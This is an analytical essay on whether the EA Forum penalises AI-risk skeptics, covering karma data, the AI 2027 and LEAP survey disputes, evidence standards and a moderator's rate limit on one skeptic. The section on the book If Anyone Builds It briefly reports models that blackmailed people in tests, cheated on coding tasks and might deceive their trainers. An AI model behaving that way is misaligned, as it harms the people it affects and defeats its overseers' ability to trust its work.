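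Effort probably explains some of the difference. The median reading time, as estimated by the Forum, is 19 minutes for titotal's 13 posts and three minutes for Bouchard's 11. Several of Bouchard's posts relay other people's statements, such as those of the roboticist Rodney Brooks or Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Bouchard's longest post, a 17-minute argument that self-driving cars are far from solved, also scored highest, with 56. But an 11-minute essay arguing that scaling up current methods won't produce general intelligence got only 8, and a two-minute prediction that there would be no AGI on 1 January 2030 got 46.

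Length is a poor proxy for quality, and readers may judge quality partly by whether they like the conclusion. Bouchard argues that on a controversial subject, people who downvote what they consider bad reasoning will mostly end up downvoting what they disagree with, and so almost never downvotes on those grounds. Bouchard seems right about the direction of the bias, but the argument doesn't show how large it is, and the Forum would have other problems if readers never downvoted bad reasoning.

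The effect of reputation on votes is harder to separate from that of quality, since people usually earn a reputation by writing good posts. Two posts about a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts offer a little evidence. Bouchard described a major flaw in the survey in November 2025, and titotal explained an error in it three weeks later. Bouchard's post scored 39 and titotal's 40. If readers automatically gave titotal more credit, the scores should have been further apart, although titotal may have lost some votes by coming second.

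The other pair had the opposite result. In May 2025 a user posted a link to an essay by Toby Ord about how the success rates of AI agents fall on longer tasks, and got 6 karma. Ord posted the full essay in February 2026 and got 28. His fame may have helped, but so may including the full text and publishing several related essays that week. Neither pair involves a claim that AI is safe, so they are better evidence about the effect of a name than about the effect of skepticism.

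Tone could matter too. Fodor's "Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030" and Bouchard's "AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely" appeared five months apart, take about the same time to read and reach similar conclusions, but Fodor's post scored 134 and Bouchard's scored 24. Bouchard's title may have put some readers off because it states a flat conclusion, while Fodor's describes a personal doubt. But the two posts also use different arguments, and Fodor's scores vary widely. In February 2025, less than three months before the post that scored 134, Fodor published a long critique of AI benchmarks that scored 12.

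A post's subject probably also affects how many votes it gets. A broad essay can get votes from nearly everyone on the site, while a technical one gets them mostly from the few readers able to judge it. titotal's second most popular post on the page, after the critique of *AI 2027*, is "Motivation gaps", which is about the community and has 219. A detailed post on the limits of computational science has 59.

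### The same posts on LessWrong

When a skeptical post is published on two sites, its author, argument and tone are the same, so a difference in scores has to come from the readers or the voting system. In March 2023 Quintin Pope published a long reply to Yudkowsky on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, where it scored 363 and 166 respectively. One might have expected a lower score on LessWrong, since Yudkowsky founded the site and many of its users share his worries.

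LessWrong also has a page on AI risk skepticism, and 12 posts appear on both that page and the Forum's. Seven scored higher on LessWrong, four scored higher on the Forum, and one got 3 points on each. Pope's other post on the list, an argument about evolution as an analogy for AI, got 214 points on LessWrong and 43 on the Forum. titotal's argument that AGI systems won't be fanatical maximisers got 5 on LessWrong and 43 on the Forum.

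LessWrong might simply give more karma to anything about AI. In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, Kniejski (2025) examined 189 posts cross-posted between the sites over about seven months of 2025, and estimated how LessWrong karma rose with Forum karma for each subject. For posts about AI risks, predictions and scenarios, 100 points on the Forum corresponded to about 151 on LessWrong, compared with about 35 for posts about causes other than AI.

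The same calculation for the 12 skeptical posts gives about 146 points on LessWrong for every 100 on the Forum. That is almost the same as for AI risk posts in general, so the Forum doesn't seem any less friendly to skeptics than LessWrong. Pope's reply to Yudkowsky did better on LessWrong than the roughly 250 points the general pattern predicts, and Grace's essay did somewhat worse than predicted.

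The match may be partly luck. Kniejski warned that outliers strongly affected the results, and two or three large scores dominate the calculation for the skeptical posts too. Most of those posts are from 2022 to 2024, before the period Kniejski studied. If both sites penalised skeptics equally, comparing them would not reveal it.

### What a score leaves out

A post's karma depends partly on when it was published. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a 2021 analysis of about 5,000 Forum posts, found that average karma had risen steadily since the site's early years before levelling off somewhat in the last two years. To correct for this, it divided each post's score by the average for its month. A commenter attributed a sharp jump around December 2018 to the introduction of weighted and strong votes. The site never reweighted older votes.

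Fodor published a five-part critique of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in that same month, and the parts have scores between 3 and 22. Fodor's critical review of *The Precipice*, from May 2020, scored 111. The site had changed a lot by then, and later parts of a series tend to lose readers, so the higher score doesn't mean that the Forum had suddenly begun to welcome skeptics. Typical scores have fallen more recently, from 45.5 in 2023 to 19 in 2025 for the non-skeptical forecasting posts, so a skeptic who joined in 2025 and compared new posts with the famous ones from 2022 could easily feel singled out.

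Net scores also hide disagreement. Suppose every vote counts for one point. A post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes then has the same score as one with 20 upvotes and none against, though 30 people disliked the first and nobody disliked the second. The 2021 analysis tried to capture this with a formula borrowed from Reddit:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count ÷ larger count)

The divided post scores 80^0.6, or about 14. A post with no downvotes scores zero. Controversy on the Forum was low overall, with spikes in 2016 and 2018 and a steady decline afterwards. Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, norms or individuals, but so did several of the best-received ones. The analysis didn't examine AI risk skepticism separately, and it ended before most of the posts discussed here were published.

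Bouchard's posts may have divided readers more than titotal's did, judging by the number of comments. Bouchard's 11 posts on the skepticism page have a total of 262 karma and 265 comments, or about one comment per point of karma. The 13 by titotal have 1,175 karma and 202 comments, or about one comment per six points. People were clearly reading Bouchard's posts and wanted to argue, but some of the comments may be Bouchard's own replies, and people can argue at length without downvoting.

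High karma can likewise reflect attention more than approval. *EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of the Forum's 2023 data, ranked labels by the average karma of their posts. Criticism of the movement's organisations came second, of its culture third and of its work fifth. According to the analysis, this ranking measured engagement more than reception. The year was also unusual because the community was still arguing about the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of its largest donors. Still, titotal earned the ninth-most karma of any user that year while openly criticising many of the movement's views.

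These figures exclude comments because the topic pages list only posts. Comments may affect skeptics' daily experience more than posts do. According to *EA EDA*, the average post in 2023 got 4.55 times as much karma as the average comment, so one strong downvote typically removes a larger share of a comment's karma. Comments also appear in the middle of arguments, where readers may be annoyed and have less text to judge how careful the writer is.

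Bouchard's complaints fit this pattern. Bouchard reported losing karma for giving standard definitions of machine learning terms and for pointing out the survey error, which the Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged and corrected. Bouchard's post about the error has about twice the median karma for forecasting posts that year. Upvotes outweighed any downvotes on that post, but comments making the same point could still have scored badly.

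### A test with new names

Bouchard asked another Forum user, whose opinions were more popular, to imagine opening a pseudonymous account and using it to argue that near-term AGI is very unlikely. Bouchard was sure that the user would earn much less karma per contribution, even if they took just as much care as before.

Bouchard might well be right, but that result wouldn't show a penalty for skepticism, because the new account would lose the user's reputation as well as their popular opinions. A fair test needs at least two new accounts, one skeptical and one not, whose posts are similar in timing, length, tone, subject and quality. For example, one post could expose a statistical error in a forecast of early AGI, and the other an equally serious error in a forecast of late AGI. Judges who don't know the study's purpose could check that the posts are equally good, with the conclusions hidden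 where possible.

Adding established authors to the test would show whether reputation protects skeptics. Readers may accept doubts from titotal that they would downvote from a newcomer. If so, the high scores of well-known skeptics would be a poor guide to how new skeptics' posts will score.

The study would need many posts because karma varies so much. The middle half of the non-skeptical forecasting posts from 2025 scored between about 10 and 35. With that variation and the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a penalty that halved scores would take about 30 posts on each side. Detecting a 30% cut would take a little over 100 on each side. That many carefully matched posts from new accounts would be a nuisance to the Forum, and users might well notice. The researchers would also be deceiving people who came to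 discuss a serious subject in good faith.

A less intrusive version could show volunteers real but unfamiliar posts, vary the author name shown, and ask how they would vote. This would isolate the effect of reputation, but people who know they are in a study may vote more fairly than they do when annoyed.

The Forum's voting records would be the most useful evidence on existing posts. Staff could publish total upvotes and downvotes for skeptical and comparable posts without naming voters. They could also check whether users whose votes carry more weight rate skeptical posts lower than other users do. Researchers would still need to account for quality and tone, which language models can now help measure. *EA Forum cards* used GPT-5.5 to grade up to ten posts from each of the Forum's 30 highest-karma users on 41 measures, including tone, stance and quality. A study of skeptics would also have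 to grade posts by little-known authors and check that the model didn't mark arguments down because of their conclusions.

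## How skeptical posts are answered

Commenters usually give reasons for their reaction to a post and voters don't have to, so replies are more useful than scores for checking whether skeptical posts are held to a higher standard of evidence. Readers may object to a post's conclusion, its reasoning or its tone. If they ask for more evidence, they are treating the post unequally only if they don't ask the same of the work it criticises.

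Four posts from 2025 and 2026 drew enough discussion to examine in this way. Because they are few and hand-picked, they can't show how often skeptics face unequal demands. Posts that nobody answered are missing, as are the reasons of readers who downvoted without commenting. Some people also appear more than once, since Bouchard wrote one of the posts and encouraged another user to share a second. There are also no matching posts arguing that AI is dangerous to compare them with.

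### A forecast that always reaches infinity

*AI 2027* included a model to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. titotal (2025), a computational physicist, examined the model's code and reasoning in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading.

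One of the model's two methods starts from measurements by METR, a research group that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a person would need. The modellers assumed that in 2025 AI could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success and that this length would first double in 4.5 months. In one version of the forecast, every later doubling takes 4.5 months too. In the other, which got a little under half the weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the two versions go like this:

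| Doublings | Length of task | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 262,144 hours | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 275 billion hours | 180 | 44.3 |

The last column never exceeds 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), however many doublings there are, and the curve reaches infinity at 45 months. The starting point therefore hardly matters. titotal calculated that an AI starting out limited to one-nanosecond tasks would still pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029.

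titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted good reasons for choosing it and found few. The modellers hadn't explained the figure of 10% and had treated it as certain. One of their supporting arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them, pointed towards slower progress if it pointed anywhere. The write-up also misdescribed parts of the code.

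Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published and agreed to delete the argument about release dates. In an early comment, the modellers wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their overall median much, and they challenged others to produce a better forecast. They later edited the comment to say that the resulting changes would plausibly move the median.

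The modellers replied in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They disagreed with most of titotal's points but admitted several mistakes, and they paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, under their scheme for rewarding people who found errors. Fixing the one bug titotal had directly identified delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including Johnson's, moved Lifland's median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029, which nearly doubled the predicted wait from the model's release, from 28 months to 55. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The modellers called such changes normal in a young field.

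The modellers conceded that they had presented their case for the accelerating curve badly, but they now thought the curve deserved more weight than they had given it. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no limit on its task length, so a trend that ends in such an AI has to reach infinity at some point. That is a decent answer to the complaint that the curve reaches infinity, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, and the predicted date depends on that number.

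titotal had argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong conceptual or empirical support. The modellers also thought this asked too much of forecasts in general, and replied that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. A student who ignores AI and starts law school is implicitly betting that AGI isn't close. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, likewise thought in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data.

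In this case, titotal accused the forecasters of setting too low a standard, and they accused titotal of demanding too much. The main replies didn't hold titotal to a stricter standard of evidence than they applied to *AI 2027*. The challenge to make a better forecast came closest to doing so, since a critic can find a fault in a model without having a rival one, but the same comment also welcomed criticism without a forecast.

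The tone of the critique bothered people more. Mowshowitz was grateful for its substance but complained that titotal could have left the word "bad" out of the title, and the modellers devoted a section of their reply to that word. Under the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article, one commenter asked people to stop faulting others for seeking status "or at least do so consistently". The commenter argued that nobody had made the same complaint about *AI 2027*, which had reached its audience through a dramatic story and many podcasts.

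Readers on the EA Forum were warmer. One commenter on titotal's post said they wished they could do maths like that. *The practical value of flawed models*, a post written in reply, called the critique phenomenal and then defended the use of imperfect forecasts. Its author had already tried the code and set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

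The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, told Bouchard that these results were a strong reason to take early AGI more seriously. Bouchard looked up the survey question and replied with *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

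The survey described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, and asked what percentage of the panel would pick each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. It did not ask for the chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose the panel has 100 members, and one expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%. The expert expects 90 members to say it happened if it does, and 10 to say so if it doesn't. The average is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26, so the expert should answer 26% despite believing the chance is 20%. This is the best answer because the institute scored answers by the square of their error. If it had scored them by the size of the error, the best answer would have been 10%.

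Benjamin Tereick posted the first substantial reply within six hours, and disclosed having recommended a major grant to the institute that year. Tereick mainly disputed another of Bouchard's complaints, that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI and so nudged people towards high forecasts. Tereick pointed out that anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and could express low expectations in other questions. Tereick argued that if the wording had badly biased the answers, it should be possible to show that they didn't match the answers to those other questions. The same day, Tereick conceded that the question could have been better phrased and that the report's summary of it was slightly inaccurate.

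Bouchard replied that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from only one version of the question. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Tereick's request comes closest in this discussion to setting a higher bar, because it left Bouchard to show that the wording had done damage when the institute hadn't shown that it was harmless. But it is also normal to ask how much a flaw matters, and Tereick asked politely.

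The readers who downvoted without commenting are harder to defend. On the first day, the user tobycrisford noticed that the post was getting significant downvotes and asked the downvoters to explain, but none of them seems to have done so. tobycrisford guessed that the phrase "major flaw" had annoyed people, but thought it was bad behaviour to downvote someone for politely pointing out a real mistake. Mathers agreed, and asked readers not to downvote Bouchard for an abrasive style and for disagreeing with the movement's consensus.

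Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, thanked Bouchard and promised to restore the words "best matching", which the summary had dropped. But Murphy defended calling the results probabilities and didn't follow Bouchard's argument about vote shares. Bouchard eventually handed that argument to titotal, thinking titotal's reputation and mathematical knowledge would make it more convincing. By 2 December, 18 days after the original post, the institute had changed the report.

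The institute's own announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, confirms the correction and now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. A comment underneath quotes the original wording, and the Forum's automatic summary of the post still refers to a 23% chance.

titotal made a better argument than Bouchard, so reputation may not be the only reason the institute listened to titotal. Bouchard imagined a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. Bouchard thought that someone who considers an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, since the experts will all agree about what happened. But the best answer under the institute's scoring rule is 51%, so Bouchard had picked the one kind of case in which the vote share does equal the probability. *Explaining a subtle but important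 error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, uses examples in which the panel can be wrong, which show clearly where the vote share and the probability differ.

Mathers admitted misreading the question while answering it. titotal thought other respondents probably had too, because the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. titotal concluded that nobody could be sure what the answers meant. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error did not affect them much. titotal accepted this, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that the announcement had cited this one twice.

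The institute never accepted that the slow scenario was too fast, and events have fit its view better than Bouchard's. In that scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. By May 2026 METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks of about three hours with 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

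Mathers largely withdrew his claim that the survey should change Bouchard's mind. But he argued in the comments on *A major flaw* that if such surveys are unreliable, Bouchard can't confidently say that effective altruists disagree with experts. This made Bouchard doubt whether he should keep citing an older survey.

But in the same reply, Bouchard put the chance of the rapid scenario at under 1 in 100,000, reasoning that it would be more surprising than being struck by lightning in the next five years. That figure is very precise for a hunch, and it appeared near a passage praising scientists for not stating numbers they can't justify. Bouchard admitted being unsure how to calibrate such small probabilities.

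### Holding AI risk to the standard of public policy

In January 2026 the user fergusq posted "Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation", asking people who warn about AI to meet the standard of evidence-based policy. Under that standard, opinions, intuitions and anecdotes don't count as evidence, and results should survive wide scrutiny and replication. In fergusq's view, much recent writing about AI relied on stories, home-made forecasting models, or evidence about one thing offered as evidence about another. METR's tasks, for example, come mostly from programming, where a computer can check the answers, so fergusq doubted they were good evidence of progress in other work.

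fergusq compared such models to railway planning. Local politicians who want a new line produce a generous forecast of passengers and revenue, and their opponents produce a gloomy one, each adjusting the assumptions until the total comes out right. fergusq didn't accuse the people behind *AI 2027* of bad faith, but thought that their model depended just as heavily on choices that ordinary readers can't check.

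One commenter disagreed, discussed a single passage, and downvoted the post as "not a helpful contribution". Judging by fergusq's answer, the commenter had objected that the critics of *AI 2027* don't represent an academic consensus either, and that part of fergusq's own post was a story. These objections apply fergusq's own standard to fergusq, so they are not a double standard. fergusq granted that there was no academic consensus against *AI 2027*, said that scientists had not taken it up, and asked which part of the post was a story.

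It is unclear whether disagreement motivated the downvote. The commenter said in one sentence that they disagreed with the post and found it unhelpful, but the Forum's norms allow downvotes only for unhelpfulness. Telling whether the post's conclusion influenced the vote would require knowing how the same person votes on equally broad complaints about skeptics. The commenter did explain the downvote, unlike the people who downvoted Bouchard.

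fergusq's standard also isn't neutral between the two sides. Nobody has replicated results about how superintelligent AI behaves, whether safe or dangerous, so a rule against drastic action without such results favours the skeptics by default. fergusq criticised the International AI Safety Report for its "evidence dilemma", the idea that acting early may waste effort while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. In its place fergusq recommended general preparedness of the kind practised in Finland, where the state plans to keep critical services running through unexpected crises. That is sensible for cheap measures that help in many emergencies. Someone who expects a danger that only costly, AI-specific measures could prevent will think that fergusq has set a bar that no warning could clear in time.

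### Whether an argument can be evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a sharper version of the same complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that automates software engineering and hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. They criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The skeptic Vasco Grilo shared the essay on the Forum at Bouchard's suggestion.

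The book argues that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody can predict, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that sufficiently powerful systems will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues objected that evolution is a poor comparison because it can only alter genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network, which is more like how a brain learns. They also expected AI to go through a long stage of being hard to control but unable to take over the world, as Microsoft is now, and thought people could find and fix problems during that stage.

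Barnett and colleagues' main complaint was about evidence. They wanted a theory that predicts something about present AI systems and could therefore turn out to be wrong, though they agreed it would be unreasonable to ask the book to produce a murderous superintelligence. The book's online supplement lists evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests and models that cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answered that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human rather than alien. This answer risks the fault they were criticising, because if good behaviour counts against the theory and bad behaviour only shows that AI resembles people, it is hard to say what a system trained on human writing could do that would count in the theory's favour.

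On the Forum, a commenter called David objected to the insistence on empirical evidence as "logical rudeness", a term Yudkowsky had used years earlier for unfair ways of arguing. Another commenter said the case for AI risk might have to rest largely on arguments, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and when researchers provoke it in current models, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason to worry that a cleverer AI will think of it too.

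The commenter is right that a sound argument can justify concern before anything has gone wrong. But an argument can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises. Here the premises include claims about what training does to AI systems, and researchers can test some of those claims now.

The two camps are also closer in practice than in their slogans, because Barnett and colleagues also made theoretical arguments, and the same commenter attacked one of them. The commenter wrote that training may adjust every connection, but it does so through a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA, so developers have much less control than the essay implies. This objection was to the essay's reasoning, not to its authors' jobs.

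Tristan, who was fairly convinced by the case for doom, didn't think the book's argument was particularly strong and wanted the essay to improve it before refuting it. Tristan argued that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Bouchard replied that this was a different argument, and that critics can hardly be blamed for answering the one in the book. The essay treated the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom, so it was fair to ask about better versions, but refuting the book doesn't require refuting every argument its readers might build from it.

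Another reader found the essay "angsty" and suspected existing hostility behind it. Bouchard blamed Yudkowsky, who had recently written that people who expect AGI to take more than 30 years are no smarter than a potted plant.

The longest argument was about money. The user Nick Laing thought the essay's arguments were reasonable but had trouble reading it in good faith, because its authors' business depends on AI advancing quickly. Bouchard answered that the same suspicion applies to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would probably lose its donors if it announced that AI was safe. Laing was astonished by the salary but still thought the founders of an AI company had more at stake.

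Barnett agreed that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but pointed to hundreds of comments and posts from 2023 onwards in which he had expressed the same doubts before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. One commenter observed that motivated reasoning is mostly self-deception, so Barnett's sincerity didn't rule it out. The same argument applies to Yudkowsky's sincerity.

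Bouchard, who admired the essay, regretted that by then only one comment had addressed its substance, while so many discussed whether money had biased somebody. Most of the comments about bias concerned Yudkowsky's pay.

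## A prolific skeptic's rate limit in 2026

In January 2026 the Forum's moderators limited Yarrow Bouchard to two comments a week. The limit was temporary at first, but the moderators soon made it indefinite and warned that a full ban might follow. Bouchard, who doubts that AGI is close, thinks the moderators were choosing which disagreement they wanted on the site. Tremlett, a moderator who leads the Forum's development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, says the problem was how she argued.

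Bouchard published at least 17 posts between 28 October 2025 and 16 January 2026, about three every two weeks, and most were about AI. Her next post was in late May. The gap is a poor measure of the rate limit's effect, because she had also announced an indefinite break in June 2025, blaming a few nasty users, and had returned within months.

### The first limit

In December 2025, before the moderators imposed their limit, the site's software had already set a milder one, restricting Bouchard to one comment a day because of recent downvotes. In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, her log of short posts since 2023, she called the system brilliant for new users but too strict for someone with her record. To end the limit she had to earn 25 net karma on new comments, which could take a while at one comment a day if readers kept downvoting them. She wrote that she was now reluctant to criticise certain organisations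 and books because a handful of annoyed readers could trigger the limit again.

The user Jason called the rate limit a soft suspension and objected to letting votes decide it. The downvotes came from a thread about MIRI, so a few people there had decided, perhaps without realising it, how often everyone else would hear from Bouchard on any subject. Some of these voters may have been arguing against her, and they could all vote without giving a name or a reason. Jason wanted low karma to prompt a moderator review instead, at least for established users.

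Another user, Thomas Kwa, looked through the downvoted comments and thought readers had often objected to the reasoning and not just the conclusion. Kwa suggested friendlier phrasing, but also thought people downvote some comments because the writer seems to belong to a rival camp, so a commenter can lose karma while being right.

Within weeks, moderators reviewed Bouchard's conduct themselves and set a stricter limit than the software had. This time a named person took responsibility, which addressed one of Jason's concerns, but that person gave his reasons in private.

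### Three private messages

By Bouchard's count, Tremlett sent her three messages, totalling 971 words. In the first, he told her that she had been temporarily limited for snarky comments. She had heard nothing from the moderators before that. When she asked for examples, he replied that he didn't have time to provide them. She also told him that she was taking the feedback to heart and had written three drafts of one comment to soften its tone.

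The last message made the limit indefinite and gave a different explanation. Tremlett wrote that her disagreements with other users were particularly unproductive, usually because she read people too literally or got too defensive. He called this "no great sin" and said she could be a valuable user if she changed how she engaged.

Later in 2026, another user publicly asked why Bouchard couldn't discuss her articles on the Forum. She answered that the moderators had made an editorial decision. As she understood it, they wanted a collaborative site without too much debate or criticism, or they disagreed with her so deeply about what the real points of dispute were that they saw no use in the discussion. She acknowledged that she was partly inferring this from an explanation she had found confusing.

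Bouchard also complained that moderators tolerated worse behaviour from others. She said people had called her stupid, accused her of bad faith and used the "made me laugh" reaction to mock her, and that moderators had removed none of the uncivil comments she reported. Tremlett answered that misuse of the laughing reaction had almost always led to at least a message from a moderator. The two accounts are compatible, since users who report a rude comment can't see a private warning and may reasonably conclude that moderators did nothing.

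### The moderators' reasons

Tremlett strongly disagreed with Bouchard's account. He wrote that the moderators had acted because of how she disagreed with people, not because she disagreed. He mainly blamed repeated sneering and snark and, to a lesser extent, exhausting and unproductive disputes. He said the moderators had not taken the decision lightly and considered disagreement a key part of the Forum's value.

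Tremlett later added that Bouchard had once written almost a fifth of the words on the Forum in a week, often in long comments full of misunderstandings that were difficult to clear up. He said that writing a lot wasn't a problem in itself, but that answering such comments took other people far more effort than writing them had taken her.

Tremlett was giving the figure from memory, and it astonished Bouchard, who said she would have responded to the concern if anyone had raised it at the time. Her complaint is fair, because a moderator could have told her about the word count in one sentence and she could easily have written less. A cap on comments is also an odd remedy for too many words, since it would allow two comments of 3,000 words but not three one-line answers. Vasco Grilo suggested limiting words per week instead.

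Tremlett had taken the idea of unequal effort from a post by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, about that site's long dispute with a user called Said. A Forum user called TFD thought the two cases were nearly opposites. The complaint about Said was that his very short comments, such as bare requests for examples, took other people much longer to answer. Bouchard explained her views at length and published plenty of posts for others to criticise. TFD also argued that readers may hesitate to downvote a simple question, but they had no trouble downvoting Bouchard, so karma was already dealing with any problem. TFD is right that the cases differ, though a long comment containing ten doubtful claims can also be exhausting to answer.

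The remark about misunderstandings does more to support Bouchard's reading, because a moderator can't identify a misunderstanding without deciding who is right. In late 2026 Bouchard was still writing that large language models seem like a dead end, although she accepted that they had become important in coding and some mathematical research. Her position had become very hard to defend by then, and a moderator could sincerely see it as an error that more replies wouldn't correct. But a moderator who limits someone partly for that reason is judging her opinions as well as her conduct. When Bouchard asked for one representative example of a misunderstanding, Tremlett said he couldn't spend more time on the matter. Readers therefore can't check whether he meant misreadings of other people's comments, which would be a matter of conduct, or unpopular views about AI.

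Snark is also hard to judge, as one exchange in the public thread showed. Bouchard suggested that moderators point to one or two bad comments, explain in plain English what was wrong with them, and perhaps show what they would have preferred. Tremlett took part of this as snark. When Bouchard said she had meant it sincerely, he apologised and said he had found it somewhat patronising, though she might not have intended that.

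Some evidence supports Tremlett's view of her tone. Bouchard had admitted in December that she probably sometimes came across as "a bit testy", though she thought she was usually responding to much harsher comments. In October 2025 she had also published what she called a polemic in harsh language, about racism in effective altruism and the influence of LessWrong. But harsh criticism of a community is different from sneering at the person one is answering, and the moderators haven't said which comments they had in mind.

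### Objections and support

Most users who joined the public discussion opposed the limit. One, who expected to disagree with Bouchard about AI, thought that nothing she had written came close to deserving a ban and that the people arguing with her had sometimes behaved worse. David Mathers, the forecaster whose citation of an AI survey had led Bouchard to find an error in it, said that arguing with her was quite stressful and that she could be reluctant to concede points. He still thought the limit was a mistake, because her comments usually had substance and anyone who disliked them could ignore them.

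fergusq, who shares some of Bouchard's skepticism, thought the decision called the moderators' neutrality into question, since much more problematic comments appeared on the site all the time. TFD made the broadest accusation, that voters and moderators treat critics more harshly than people with popular opinions. TFD based this on reading Bouchard's threads, not on a count, but was no ally of hers on AI. TFD believes that AI will require substantial government action, which will need support from people with very different views. If members struggled to talk to Bouchard, who in TFD's opinion was more pleasant than 90% of the people they would have to persuade, that was a bad sign. Even so, TFD considered the movement much more open to criticism than many online communities.

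One commenter, who had earlier criticised fergusq's post about standards of evidence, thanked the moderators. They had little time for the Forum and often stayed out of discussions because they couldn't keep up with long exchanges like this one. They spoke up partly to correct for a selection effect. People who avoid arguments with Bouchard are unlikely to join a long one about Bouchard, so the number of objectors is weak evidence of what most users think.

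The limit hindered Bouchard, though less than "two comments a week" suggests. She wrote five replies under her own short posts on 6 and 7 June 2026, so the limit seems not to have applied there. It would mainly have kept her out of other people's discussions. Some of her own discussions also moved off the site. She offered small charity bets against fast AI progress in *Invitation for bets* (2026), and in July she added a note asking anyone interested to contact her on Substack or by email.

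Other skeptics may also be affected. Bouchard wrote that she would probably advise people who doubt that AGI is imminent not to argue about it on the Forum, because it was more painful than it was worth.

### What a fair comparison would need

Determining whether moderators limited Bouchard for her opinions or her conduct would require knowing how they treat someone who writes as much, in the same tone, in favour of a popular view. Nobody in the dispute named such a person. No similar limit on other skeptics such as titotal, Fodor or Grilo has become public, which suggests that skepticism alone doesn't lead to a limit. But moderators might still have been more patient with Bouchard if they had agreed with her. They also send many warnings privately, so there may be limits that nobody has mentioned.

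A rule about volume could fall harder on skeptics even if moderators applied it evenly. Suppose that twelve readers object to a skeptic's post and two object to a conventional one. If both authors answer every objection in 300 words, the skeptic writes 3,600 words and the other author writes 600. A moderator could then truthfully say that he was responding to the volume, and the skeptic could truthfully say that her views had caused it. (She could also leave some objections unanswered, as TFD advised people to do more often.)

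*Moderator Comments*, the site's page of public notices by Addison, Cheng and colleagues, includes a three-month ban for rudeness. Moderators had already warned the user, Dubious Altruist, about repeated incivility. Bouchard's penalty was lighter, since she could still post, but by her account she got no warning first. In another notice, the moderator Will Aldred explained a user's six-month ban for trolling. The user had mostly attacked what they saw as groupthink. Aldred admitted to a "twinge" of worry about making the Forum more of an echo chamber, but thought that trolls would overrun the site if moderators never acted.

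After users appealed against a ban on an account called dstudioscode, three moderators who had not made the original decision reviewed it, replaced it with a rate limit and published their reasoning. They cited the user's general pattern of engagement as well as a post that seemed to advocate serious harm. Bouchard has not described a similar review of her own rate limit. The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* gives an email address for complaints that moderators have acted inappropriately, but she doesn't mention using it.

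### Whether moderators publish their decisions again

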